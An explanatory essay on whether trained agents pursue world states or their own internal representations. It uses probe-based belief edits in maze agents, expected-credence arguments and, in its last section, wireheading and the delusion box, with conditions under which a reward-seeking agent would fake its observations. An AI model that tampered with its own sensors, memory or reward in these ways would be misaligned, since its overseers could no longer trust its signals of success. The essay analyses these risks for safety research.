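# Whether a trained agent's goals refer to the world or to its own internal representations

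## The question, and an example of an edited belief

A trained agent is a computer program that has learned through practice how to act in some environment. In reinforcement learning, the usual method for agents that run mazes or play games, the program tries actions, a reward signal scores the results, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program to make high-scoring actions more likely. The designers choose the reward and the practice environments but do not write a goal into the program, so researchers have to find out after training what the agent pursues.

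They have to find out, among other things, what kind of thing the goal refers to. It may refer to the world state, meaning how things actually are in the agent's environment, regardless of what the agent believes. It may instead refer to the agent's own internal representations, meaning activity inside the agent that carries information about something and that its later computation uses. The question has become practical because researchers can now change such representations directly and watch what the agent does next. The agent often acts on the change, but it is easy to conclude too much from that result, as a small invented example shows.

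### A maze with two dead ends

An agent stands at a fork in a maze. Both branches lead to dead ends, and there is a piece of cheese at the end of the left one. Training has made the agent good at reaching cheese. Before it moves, an experimenter edits its network so that it represents the cheese as being on the right with credence 0.9. Credence is the probability the agent assigns to a statement, so 0.1 remains on "left". The cheese stays where it was, but the agent goes right and reaches an empty dead end.

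The experimenter has made a belief edit, which changes an internal representation of the world but not the world itself. There are two ways to interpret what happened.

On the first reading, the agent wants to be at the cheese, and the edit misled it about where the cheese was. Its goal is world-directed, meaning that whether the agent has met the goal depends on the state of the world. In the right-hand dead end, the agent has failed regardless of its internal state.

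On the second reading, the agent wants an internal variable, "I am at the cheese", to be set to true. It went right because it expected to find the cheese there and expected that finding it would set the variable to true. This goal is representation-directed, meaning that the content of the agent's own future representation determines whether the goal is met. If the variable were somehow set to true in the empty dead end, this agent would have got what it wanted.

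Both readings explain the right turn, so the turn alone doesn't favour either. In both readings, "wants" is shorthand for whatever the agent's choices aim to bring about, and doesn't imply feeling.

### Finding a representation and changing it

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. It takes in numbers that encode the input, such as a picture of a maze. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using weights set during training, and the last layer outputs a probability for each possible move. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the numbers that pass between layers, called activations, differ from one maze to the next. Researchers look for representations among these activations. The maze-solving network that Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) has 32,768 activations at a single point about halfway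 through.

A lot of activity in a network correlates with something outside it without representing that thing. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour towards the feature, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. "Information" here means the drop in uncertainty about one quantity that comes with knowing another. If the cheese is on the left or right equally often, there is one bit of uncertainty about its position, and a variable that always tracked the cheese would remove all of it. Yetman gives the example of a street map of Toronto. The map also carries information about what ink the printing factory had available, but someone who navigates by it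 does nothing that depends on the ink, so the map represents only the streets.

To find the cheese variable, a researcher would typically train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from the network's activations. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used linear probes, the simplest kind, on an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In the invented maze example, the researcher would record the activations, a list of numbers g, over a few thousand mazes, and note each time which side the cheese was on. They would then fit two lists of weights, r for "right" and l for "left", so that the score r·g (the sum of the products of matching entries) is higher than l·g when the cheese is on the right. The gap between the scores converts into a probability. A gap of ln 9, about 2.2, corresponds to a probability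 of 0.9 for "right". If the probe does well on mazes outside its training set, the activations contain the information. Bush and colleagues also trained probes on the agent's raw observation, to check that the main probes were picking up information from the network and not computing the answer within the probe.

The weights then serve for the edit. Bush and colleagues took the probe's weight list for the answer they wanted, added it to the activations, and let the network carry on computing from there. In the maze, the experimenter would add some multiple a of r − l, which widens the gap in favour of "right" by a times the squared length of r − l, and would choose a so that the gap comes to 2.2. (The Sokoban edits changed the agent's record of its own future moves rather than the location of an object, but the arithmetic is the same.)

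A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe found. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) points out that early work largely assumed it did, and that some later interventions found that networks use the information while others found that they don't. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still urge caution about drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

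Editing a representation is a natural way to test whether a model uses it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives a simple example from language. Suppose we change what looks like a model's record that the word "these" is plural, making it singular. If "apple" then becomes likelier than "apples", the model was using the record. The agent's right turn in the maze is the same kind of evidence that its choice depends on its internal representation of the cheese's location. However, 0.9 is the probe's reading, and the agent's later layers might treat the edited activity as more or less certain than that. The invented example assumes that they treat it as 0.9.

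### Beliefs, goals and the agent's model of itself

The agent receives an array of pixels and infers from them where the cheese is. The cheese's location is a latent variable, meaning a quantity in the agent's model of the world that the agent infers without observing it directly. "I am at the cheese" is another. In the minimal sense that matters for the maze, a belief is the value the agent assigns to a latent variable and acts on, or the probabilities it assigns to the possible values.

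An agent with wrong beliefs can still act sensibly given those beliefs. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B steer through grid mazes, and used probes to decode its representation of its own position and the goal square's. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong for the real grid were right for the decoded grid.

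Some researchers require more before they call something a belief. On its Alignment Science Blog, the AI company Anthropic describes testing facts that researchers had implanted in language models, such as the false claim that cakes bake best at 450°F. It checked whether a model used the fact in indirectly related reasoning and whether the fact held up under scrutiny and challenge. Facts implanted by directly editing the model's internals largely failed the first test. By that standard, an edited cheese location that affected one turn, and nothing else the agent computed about the cheese, would be a poor candidate for a belief.

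Yetman distinguishes representations that are supposed to fit the world from those that the world is supposed to fit. Beliefs are the first kind and goals are the second. If the agent's belief about where the cheese is doesn't match the maze, the belief is wrong, but if its goal doesn't match, the agent tries to change the maze or its own place in it.

The standard way to formalize a goal is with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. On the first reading, the function assigns 1 to every outcome in which the agent ends up at the cheese and 0 to the rest. With credence 0.9 in "right", the agent's expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 for going right and 0.1 for going left, so it goes right. The second reading needs a different function, which assigns 1 to outcomes in which the variable "I am at the cheese" later has the value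 true and 0 to the rest.

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an essay that sorts agents by what their utility functions range over, covers both goals about the world and goals about internal representations. The function may range over states of the environment, as with a machine that values only the number of paperclips in the universe, or over the agent's internal states, as with a "meditation bot" that cares only about inner peace. It may also range over observations or actions. A representation-directed goal is a special case of a goal about internal states, because the state in question is supposed to carry information about something else, which inner peace need not do.

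An agent can plan to make its variable true only if it can predict its own later states. An agent's self-model is the part of its model that describes the agent itself, including its sensors and future beliefs. *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the difficulties in formalising agents that are part of the world they act on. One difficulty is that such an agent must reason about itself as a physical system with modifiable parts. The maze agent's self-model would only need to predict that its variable will be true after it walks to the right.

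It is far from certain that trained networks contain separate parts corresponding to all these words. On the podcast AXRP, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, sketched a planner that considers several possible futures, scores each by some internal criterion, and acts on the best, though he first said he wasn't sure he entirely believed this account. Both readings of the maze depend on it, and neither would describe very well a network that merely matched inputs to moves.

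### Why acting through a representation is not wanting it

There is a quick argument that the second reading must be right. The agent has no contact with the cheese except through its representations, and it chooses its actions based on them, so its real goal must be some state of those representations. A commenter on *Locality of goals*, an essay about how far from a system one must look to check whether it has met its goal, bluntly claims that there are no environment goals and that the phrase is shorthand for goals that depend on inputs, internal states and outputs. Soares (2015), in *The Stamp Collector*, discusses the same argument applied to a stamp-gathering robot, which someone might say only maximises an internal stamp counter.

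The premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. As Soares describes it, the robot builds a model of the world from its sensor data, predicts how many stamps each action would lead to, and takes the action it predicts will lead to the most stamps. The predictions it makes with the model are about stamps.

The quick argument also proves too much, because it rules out every goal in turn and so can't support one over another. Suppose the maze agent did want its "I am at the cheese" variable to be true at the end of the walk. The agent can only aim at that future value by representing it now. By the same reasoning, the agent wants its present representation of the value rather than the value itself, and so on indefinitely.

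Once the trivial sense is set aside, the second reading is a substantive claim. On either reading, the agent's current representation of the cheese's location guides its choice at the fork. The readings disagree about what the agent scores when it looks ahead to the end of the corridor, which could be where it and the cheese will be or what value its variable will hold. *Locality of goals* draws the same contrast with a simpler device. A controller could have the goal of making its sensor read 23 or the goal of keeping the room at 23 °C, and it might consult the same sensor in either case. The commenter who denied that environment goals exist concedes something close to this, that a system can check its memory to see whether it has succeeded without having the goal of making its memory record success.

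### Cheese or corner is a separate question

Real maze-solvers raise another puzzle about goals that is easy to confuse with this one. Mini and colleagues examined a network trained on mazes where the cheese was always in the top right, within a 5 × 5 block of squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between them, its choice could be predicted with 82.4% accuracy from three distances (corner to cheese, fork to cheese along the path, and fork to cheese in a straight line). Always guessing the cheese was 71.4% accurate. The network seems to pursue both targets, depending on the maze.

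That question is about which property of the world the agent pursues. The cheese and the corner are both in the maze, and each goal has a representation-directed counterpart, in which the agent wants its internal representation "I am at the cheese" or "I am in the corner" to register as true. Moving the cheese away from the corner distinguishes cheese-seekers from corner-seekers, but it doesn't distinguish either of them from its counterpart.

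Mini and colleagues could partly redirect the network by raising a single activation. They call the activity that tracks the cheese a goal representation, which is confusing because a record of where the cheese is functions as a belief. The goal is whatever makes the network head for the recorded spot.

### What turns on the answer

The two kinds of agent behave alike as long as walking to the cheese is the only way to make the variable true. They can behave differently once an agent can alter its own sensors or memory. Suppose that at the fork the agent could permanently set its "I am at the cheese" variable to "true". The world-directed agent would gain nothing, since it can predict that the cheese would be no nearer, and it has some reason to keep its records accurate because it uses them to navigate. The representation-directed agent would fully achieve its goal without taking a step.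 This is called wireheading, which means raising an internal measure of success without bringing about the success.

World-directed and representation-directed goals carry different risks, so they call for different precautions. *Locality of goals* links goals about a system's input to wireheading and gaming the specification. It links goals about the environment to other dangers: the system may pursue subgoals that help with almost any goal, such as acquiring resources, and may destroy things of value that its goal leaves out. Someone who mistakes a representation-directed agent for a world-directed one might well leave its memory writable, reasoning that an agent that wants cheese has no use for a false record of having found some.

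## Why following an edited belief fits both readings

Anyone deciding whether to leave an agent's memory writable would like to learn the agent's goal by watching its behavior. The edited maze doesn't help them do this, because an agent that follows an edited belief could have a goal that refers to the world or one that refers to its own representations. A short argument from probability theory shows why the observation doesn't settle which. A fuller account of what a goal can refer to makes it easier to see where this result holds and where it doesn't.

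### Four things a goal can be about

In their essay on Cartesian world models, Xu and Hubinger draw a boundary around the agent, with environment states outside it and internal states inside. Observations cross inwards and actions cross outwards. At each step, the agent's internal state determines an action, which changes the environment. The environment then produces a new observation, which changes the internal state. A utility function can be defined over any of these four kinds of variable or over a mixture of them.

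Agents that value only one kind of thing can be odd. Xu and Hubinger's "twitch-bot" values twitching and none of its effects. An agent that values only its observations would be content in a well-made virtual reality, and one that values only an internal state might choose to have wires in its brain produce that state.

Even a thermostat's goal can be described in several ways. The goal seems to be about the room, but the thermostat responds only to the temperature right next to its sensor, so one could say that its goal is to observe a certain reading. Each reading puts it in exactly one internal state, so one could equally say that its goal is to be in that state. Or its goal could be to heat when it registers cold and cool when it registers warmth, which is a goal about internal states and actions together. Xu and Hubinger find the first and last of these descriptions strained, and see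 no reason to favour observations over internal states or the reverse.

*Locality of goals* discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that a simple thermostat hardly has beliefs about heat, because someone could connect its mechanism to other inputs and outputs and have it regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. As an engineer adds a camera, a position sensor and some general reasoning, the mechanism fits fewer other jobs, until in practice it could only be about the heat in the room. *Math for AI safety* (2026) similarly says that a thermostat pursues its target temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay fixed. An agent that kept succeeding after someone rewired those mechanisms would need a world model to keep track of what each one does.

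Both tests measure whether a system represents the world, and an agent that finds cheese in thousands of unfamiliar mazes does much better on them than a thermostat. But both readings already assume that the agent represents the world, so the tests don't favor either one.

The other hard case is an imaginary person, Alice, who refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality. The natural explanation is that she cares about her environment and knows the simulation wouldn't change it. But Alice learns about her environment only through observation, so Xu and Hubinger can write a utility function over observations that produces exactly the same behavior. It gives high values to pleasant observations and a very low value to the observation of entering a simulation. They also write a utility function over internal states that produces the same behavior. Alice won't take drugs that act directly on her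 mood, so this function gives a very low value to the state of having decided to take them.

### How far from the agent one has to look

*Locality of goals* also proposes a way to measure the difference. The measure is the radius of the smallest ball, centred on the agent in a model of the world, that contains everything needed to check whether the agent has met its goal. The smaller the radius, the more local the goal. The goal that a sensor reads 23 has a radius close to zero, while the goal that nobody dies of cancer requires a ball that contains the whole world. If the model includes time, the ball also extends into the past and future.

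Checking whether "the agent is at the cheese" in the maze requires looking at the agent's surroundings, while checking whether "the agent's variable reads true" requires looking only inside the agent. Neither can be checked until the end of the walk. A representation-directed goal can therefore be local in space but not in time, which is why an agent with such a goal still plans ahead and walks down corridors.

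A commenter on the essay listed several problems with the measure. If part of the agent's memory sits 200 miles away, it isn't obvious whether the radius should be 200 miles. Someone could carry the room with the thermostat's target temperature to the other side of the continent, so in the worst case almost any goal about the environment has an unlimited radius. The commenter suspected that the measure would sort goals into just two bins. It would also give the same number to caring about one vase in a distant galaxy and caring about the whole galaxy. Two bins would be enough for the present question. A bigger limitation here is that the measure assumes the system's goal is already known, so it describes the difference between the readings but doesn't help detect it.

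### The two scores at the fork

Let G be the statement that the agent is at the cheese when the walk ends, and let a be an action such as going right. A world-directed agent scores the action by P(G | a), the probability it now assigns to G if it does a.

Suppose the representation-directed agent's variable holds its later credence in G, a number between 0 and 1, instead of simply true or false, and that the agent's utility is this number. At the fork, the agent doesn't know what its later credence will be, because that depends on what it will observe. So it scores an action by the probability-weighted average of the credences it might end up with.

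Now suppose that the agent expects to update honestly. This means that after observation O its credence in G will be P(G | O, a), the probability its present model gives to G in light of that observation, and that nothing else will move the credence. The score is then

E[P(G | O, a) | a] = Σ P(o | a) × P(G | o, a) = Σ P(G and o | a) = P(G | a),

where the sums run over every observation o the agent might make. The first step writes out the average. In the second, the probability of an observation times the probability of G given that observation is the probability of both together. The third adds up all the ways in which G could be true. The result is the world-directed agent's score. It follows from the definitions alone, and it holds for every action, so the two agents rank their options identically.

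The edited agent assigns probability 0.9 to the cheese being on the right. If it goes right and gets a clear look on arrival, it expects to end up with credence 1 nine times in ten and credence 0 otherwise, which averages 0.9. If it goes right and never looks, its credence stays at 0.9. If it goes right and its sensor is correct 80% of the time, it expects a report of cheese with probability 0.74, which would raise its credence to about 0.973, and a report of no cheese with probability 0.26, which would lower it to about 0.692. The average is still 0.9. If it goes left, its average credence that the cheese is there is 0.1 in all three cases.

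If the experimenter sets the credence for "right" to any number p, both agents score going right at p and going left at 1 − p, so varying the strength of the edit wouldn't distinguish them. Their scores match even though the edited belief is false, because the probabilities in the calculation are the agent's own. When either agent reaches the empty dead end and looks, its credence in G falls to 0, which gives it a reason to turn round and try the other branch. The equality holds for whole plans as well as single moves, and also for goals that come in degrees. An agent that wants as much cheese as possible and an agent that wants its later estimate of the cheese to be as high as possible will choose alike, if they expect to update honestly.

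The underlying identity is well known under several names. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains it as a balance in which a high chance of weak evidence one way has to offset a low chance of strong evidence the other way. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) presents it as a rule for rational belief, under which thinking about what one might observe should not change one's probabilities, because it adds no information. Economists have come closer to the maze case. *Can Anticipatory Feelings Explain Anomalous Choices of Information Sources?* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2004) models people whose utility depends directly on their own later beliefs, as it might for someone prone to anxiety or hope. These people update by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on evidence. If such a person's utility were just their later credence in some good outcome, every source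 of information about that outcome would be worth the same to them.

### Moving a goal onto observations and actions

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has given a related argument that applies to any utility function. Divide the variables in an agent's model into observations, actions and latent variables, and write them as X_O, X_A and X_L. The agent picks actions to maximise the expected value of a utility function u(X) that may depend on all of them. Then average the latent variables out:

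u′(X_O, X_A) = E[u(X) | X_O, X_A].

The new function depends only on what the agent observes and does. Maximising its expected value leads to the same choices, because averaging over the latent variables first and then over the observations gives the same result as averaging over both at once. Wentworth concludes that behaviour alone can't distinguish preferences about latent variables from preferences about observations and actions.

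In the maze, u′(o, a) is P(G | o, a). It is 1 if the agent went right and clearly sees cheese, and 0 if it went right and sees a bare wall. Under honest updating, the same expression gives the agent's later credence, but valuing u′ is different from valuing that credence. The function u′ works like a fixed table filled in using the agent's present model, while the later credence is a physical state of the agent that something other than evidence might change. Suppose the agent could stay at the fork and flip its own record to "true". The table assigns this 0, because there is no cheese at the fork according to the present model. An agent that maximised u′ would therefore leave its record alone, as a world-directed agent would. So an experiment showing that an agent doesn't care about its future credence wouldn't rule out that it maximises u′.

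A table can stop matching the agent's behavior when the agent's beliefs are edited. Suppose the agent initially gave only 0.05 to the cheese being on the right, and that it can't check for the cheese on arrival. A table filled in before the edit lists "went right" at 0.05 and "went left" at 0.95. The edit changes what the agent believes about the cheese, but the table has no entry for the cheese, so an agent that valued the table for its own sake would still go left. To match an agent that follows the edit, the table would have to be recomputed every time the agent's beliefs changed. Rewriting u as a table is exact for one fixed set of beliefs, but over many different edits u is a much more compact description than many separate tables.

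### Where the equality fails

The scores can differ in four cases: the agent foresees a change to its representation that isn't caused by evidence, values credence non-linearly, expects to lose its record, or expects to have no later representation.

Philosophers know the question of evidence as the problem of Reflection, after Bas van Fraassen's principle that a person's credence in a statement should equal their expected future credence in it. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) argues that this is good advice only if the agent is certain that it will update by conditionalising (moving to the credence it now assigns given the new evidence) and that whatever it later takes as evidence will be true. Briggs also assumes that the agent knows its own credences, that it will receive exactly one of its possible bodies of evidence, and that it can reasonably be sure that conditionalising is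 the right way to update.

Briggs discusses the counterexample of a drug that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone about to take it can predict that confidence but has no reason to share it. The equivalent in the maze is a switch at the fork that sets the agent's credence in G to 0.99 and leaves the agent where it is. The world-directed agent scores flipping the switch at 0 and goes right, which it scores at 0.9, while the representation-directed agent scores flipping the switch at 0.99 and flips it.

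Briggs also gives a correction term that can be used to calculate the difference between the scores. For each credence r that the agent might later have, let D be the amount by which the agent expects r to exceed what its evidence would then support. The agent's present credence in G, given that its later credence will be r, is r − D. The representation-directed score therefore exceeds the world-directed score by the average of D over the possible values of r. For the switch, the difference is 0.99 − 0 = 0.99.

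Mistakes in updating don't break the equality unless they are biased in one direction. Briggs describes "Rational Joe", a character from an earlier paper by Green and Hitchcock, who knows that he sometimes misjudges evidence but expects to overrate it as much as he underrates it. His average D is zero, so his expected future credence still equals his present one. Faked observations break the equality only if the agent expects to be fooled by them. An agent that puts a picture of cheese in front of its own camera, and expects to remember doing so, will not treat the picture as evidence of cheese. This matters for the delusion box, an imaginary device for rewriting one's own observations, which the next section discusses.

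A courtroom example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows the effect of valuing credence non-linearly. A judge convicts if her credence in guilt reaches 0.5, and she starts at 0.3. The prosecutor, who wants a conviction regardless of guilt, chooses which investigation to run and must report the result honestly. His best choice points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Such a result comes up 60% of the time and raises the judge's credence to exactly 0.5, so she convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty. Her average credence is still 0.3. Honest updating fixes the average of later credences, and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that it doesn't restrict them in any other way, so anyone who benefits from credences above a certain level can gain by changing how they are spread around that average.

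The agent in the maze can choose what evidence it will see and then update on it. Suppose it gets utility 1 if its later credence in G is at least 0.95, and 0 otherwise. If it goes right and doesn't look, its credence stays at 0.9 and its utility is 0. If it takes a clear look, it reaches credence 1 with probability 0.9, so its expected utility is 0.9. It does better with a faulty sensor that always reports cheese when there is cheese and also reports it 47% of the time when there isn't. That sensor reports cheese with probability 0.947, and the report raises the agent's credence to just over 0.95. This agent would therefore give up some utility to replace the clear look with the faulty sensor. A world-directed agent that has finished its walk, and can no longer act on what it sees, wouldn't give up any utility for either.

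Milder curves have smaller effects. An agent that values the square of its credence scores 0.9 with a clear look and 0.81 without, so it prefers to look. An agent that values the square root scores 0.9 with a clear look and about 0.95 without, so it prefers not to. A true-or-false variable, like the one in the original maze example, also belongs in this group if the agent sets it to "true" once it is confident enough. This variable matches the world-directed score when the agent expects a clear look at the end, but may not when the agent expects to remain unsure.

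The two readings can also score actions differently when the agent expects to lose a memory. Briggs takes an example from William Talbott in which someone eating spaghetti expects to forget the meal and remember only that they have spaghetti one night in ten. Their later credence that they ate spaghetti tonight will be 0.1, but they have no good reason to doubt it now, with the plate in front of them. If a reset will return the maze agent's credence in G to 0.5 before the moment its utility function refers to, then left and right both score 0.5 for the representation-directed agent and it has no reason to prefer either, while the world-directed agent still goes right.

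A record can also stop being useful without anyone altering it. Briggs retells a story by Frank Arntzenius in which monks toss a fair coin to decide whether a traveller goes to Shangri-la by the mountains or by the sea. If the traveller goes by sea, the monks will replace their memories of the trip with memories of the mountains. A traveller on the mountain path knows which route they are on, but also knows that on arrival, their genuine memories will leave them only 50% confident that they came that way.

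Finally, the agent may have no later representation to score. Suppose the right-hand dead end switches the agent off on arrival. Going right still has a world-directed score of 0.9, since G can be true of an agent that is no longer running. Its representation-directed score is undefined until we assign the missing credence a value. If that value is 0, a representation-directed agent goes left, which scores 0.1. If the utility function instead uses the agent's last credence before it stopped, the two scores agree again.

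All of these differences affect the agent's choices through its predictions. An agent whose self-model leaves out the switch, the reset or the shutdown will choose as if that event were not going to happen.

### What behaviour can rule out

Xu and Hubinger argue that an observer usually cannot tell from an agent's behaviour which of the four things its utility function ranges over. The observer can always describe the agent as a list of the actions it takes for each combination of observations and internal states. Under reasonable assumptions, the observer can then construct utility functions of many types that produce the same list, which is how the invented Alices are built.

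They allow some exceptions. For example, an agent's environment might be a single switch that it can either toggle or leave alone. If the agent always toggles it, it can't simply be pursuing a state of the switch, because an agent that preferred "on" would stop once the switch was on. Similarly, if an agent could stay in its current internal state but keeps cycling through the same series of states, its utility can't depend on internal states alone. And if an agent ever takes two different actions when the same actions are available each time, it isn't pursuing an action alone.

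A commenter objected that none of this works, because a utility function that assigns 0 to everything makes any behaviour optimal. An agent with that function might toggle the switch forever or never touch it. Xu and Hubinger conceded the point and added the assumption that every possible history has a different utility. They think this is plausible for a complex utility function over a limited domain, such as actions or observations, but probably false for a simple utility function over world states.

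This reply doesn't help much with the maze. The world-directed function there gives 1 to every outcome in which the agent ends up at the cheese, by whatever route, so an enormous number of histories tie. It seems better to make the weaker assumption that the agent is non-trivial. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) remarks that people who work out an agent's rewards from its behaviour usually believe this. If the agent with the switch cares about the switch at all, it must prefer one position to the other, and then constant toggling makes no sense. But Xu and Hubinger's definition lets utility vary with the time step, and an agent that wants the switch on at even steps and off at odd steps would toggle forever while caring only about the switch. So the exception also has to assume that the agent's preferences stay the same over time.

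Watching an agent in more than one environment generally helps to identify its goals. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability* has an example in which an observer can't tell from one environment whether a state y is rewarding. The observer learns from a second environment that it is, and from a third roughly how the agent weighs y against another state x. The agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four steps away. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that two utility functions can fit an expert's behaviour in a single environment equally well, even though some other policy is almost optimal under one and far from optimal under the other. It also proves that demonstrations in several environments can resolve the ambiguity.

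The same problem arises for beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments affect patients, in a setting where blood pressure also affects the outcome. The AI must then choose a treatment for new patients whose blood pressure another drug holds fixed. The paper constructs two internal models the AI could have, which agree on everything observed so far. For the new patients, the first treatment succeeds 20% of the time and the second 80% in one model, while the rates are 80% and 40% in the other. Someone who had only watched the AI at work couldn't tell which model it had, and so couldn't predict its choice.

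*Math for AI safety* sets out a more encouraging theorem by Richens and Everitt. Roughly, an agent that responds nearly optimally to every local change in its environment must contain an approximately correct causal model of the parts that matter to its utility, and an observer can infer that model from the agent's behaviour under those changes. But the method requires a known utility function, and in the maze the observer is still trying to find that function.

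Adding more mazes is not enough to distinguish the two readings. The equality holds in every maze where the agent expects to update honestly and values its credence linearly, as long as the credence will still exist and will not have been erased. New walls, cheese positions and distances don't change these conditions. A thousand such mazes could show very precisely how the agent trades cheese against distance, and the results would still fit both readings. The varied environments have to include some in which the agent foresees that its credence will stop tracking the cheese, and the behavioural experiments in a later section depend on this.

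### Preferring the simpler description

Since many descriptions fit, Xu and Hubinger suggest choosing the simplest. They would call an agent environment-based if its behaviour is easier to describe as maximising something about the environment than as maximising anything else. They compare this to finite automata in computer science. A finite automaton reads a string one letter at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. In a deterministic automaton, each letter leads to exactly one next state. A nondeterministic automaton can have several possible next states, and accepts the string if any possible path ends in an accepting state. Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent that accepts exactly the same strings, but the equivalent often needs exponentially more states. To check whether the tenth letter from the end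 of a string of a's and b's is a b, a nondeterministic automaton needs 11 states and a deterministic one needs 1,024. It is reasonable to call a machine nondeterministic when that gives a much shorter description, even though the label isn't a fact about which strings the machine accepts.

Saying that Alice cares about her environment explains why she refuses both the simulation and the drugs. The function over observations needs a special penalty for entering simulations, and the function over internal states needs one for deciding to take drugs. Each new way she could fool herself would probably need another penalty.

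It works much less well for the maze agent at the fork. "It wants to be at the cheese" and "it wants a high credence that it is at the cheese" both cover everything the agent has done, and neither needs a special penalty. The sentence about the cheese is shorter in English, but in terms of the network's activations, the variable that holds the credence might be easier to specify than cheese. Automata have an agreed measure of complexity, the number of states, and the difference can be a factor of a hundred. Xu and Hubinger concede that they don't know the right measure for agents and only think that one probably exists.

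Alice is an easy case mainly because we know she refuses delusions when someone offers them. The rival descriptions need penalties to account for those refusals, and would need none if nobody had ever offered her a simulation or a drug. Simplicity is therefore most informative once an agent has faced a foreseen mismatch, a situation in which it can predict that its representation will differ from the world. Before that, simplicity can mislead. Xu and Hubinger point out that an agent that doesn't know it can fool its sensors acts the same whether it values observations or the environment. If we favoured the environment because that description is shorter, we would be wrong about every sensor-valuing agent that hadn't yet discovered it could fool its sensors.

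Describing a machine's behaviour is also different from knowing how it works. If someone built the deterministic checker with all 1,024 states, the shorter 11-state description would predict its output perfectly but be wrong about what is inside. Xu and Hubinger likewise distinguish the simplest utility function that explains an agent's behaviour from the one, if any, that the agent explicitly computes with. They say that finding the second requires looking inside the agent.

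### Goals the agent can never check

The commenter who claimed that there are no environment goals also argued that an agent, however far it searches, can consult only its inputs and its own internal state. It can't be certain even that it has eaten an ice cream, since a magician or a virtual reality machine might have deceived it. Wentworth's rewriting seems to strengthen this argument, because it turns any goal about the environment into one about observations and actions without changing any of the agent's choices.

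An agent can aim at something without checking whether it succeeded. *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth's essay on what the variables in a person's model of the world refer to, gives the example of paying someone to etch your name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system on a spacecraft. You want your name to be on the plaque, even though you might never find out if it was left off. The mathematics of expected utility doesn't require an agent to learn the utility it actually got.

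The agent also doesn't need to work out the value of the whole world. As Wentworth explains in the same essay and a later review of it, a decision only requires comparing options, so the agent can ignore whatever its actions don't predictably affect. A person can care about the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever estimating it. But an agent's choices can't show observers its preferences about things that no available choice affects.

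The objection also confuses what is true with what someone believes is true, which people can easily distinguish. Briggs quotes the philosopher G. E. Moore, who granted that he couldn't at any given moment separate what is true from what he thinks is true. He could still distinguish the two meanings, because he understood what it would be for one of his beliefs to be false. Similarly, the agent at the switch can predict, using only its present beliefs, that flipping the switch will leave it with a credence of 0.99 and no cheese. If goals about the environment were really goals about internal states, every agent would flip the switch, but a world-directed agent doesn't.

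Xu and Hubinger admit that the boundary between agent and environment belongs to their model and isn't a real feature of the world. The agent's memory is a physical object, as much a part of the world as the cheese is. Someone could therefore claim that every goal is about the environment, with as much justification as the commenter had for claiming that none is, but neither claim affects the choice at the switch.

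## Wireheading and agents that can deceive themselves

An agent that flips the switch at the fork is wireheading. The name comes from experiments on rats that Olds and Milner published in 1954. When a rat pushed a bar, a wire carried current into the reward centre of its brain (Hibbard 2013, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*). The rats neglected eating to keep activating the wire (Hibbard 2012, *Model-based Utility Functions*).

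It isn't clear from this what the rats' goals referred to. A rat that pressed the bar by accident would get a burst of stimulation, which would make it more likely to press again even if it had never aimed to stimulate itself. The theorists who borrowed the term "wireheading" mostly write about agents that choose to tamper because they foresee the effect.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines what very capable agents would do if they could rewrite their own observations. The agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment that fits its history. A delusion box sits between the agent and the rest of its environment and can replace each observation before it reaches the agent. Each of the agent's actions consists of an ordinary action and a program for the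 box to run. At the start, the box passes on every observation unchanged.

They consider four agents that differ in their utility functions and in how they weigh the future. They assume that each agent has explored enough to be fairly sure the box exists. They present most of their results as arguments rather than proofs.

The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and its utility is that number. It would program the box to report a reward of 1 forever. Let p be its probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it would expect if the box exists and goes unused. Using the box is worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), which assumes full reward in any world without the box. The agent will use the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r). If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without using the box, the threshold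 is about 67%, and if it expects 0.9, the threshold is about 91%.

The goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and the utility halves with each step it takes to get there. It programs the box to produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success. Suppose reaching the real goal takes ten steps and faking it with the box takes one. Faking it then yields 2⁹ = 512 times as much utility if it works, so the agent will try it even if it thinks there is only a 1 in 500 chance that the box exists.

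The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for correctly predicting its next observation. It has the box output something trivially predictable, which blocks out the complicated world that would have caused errors.

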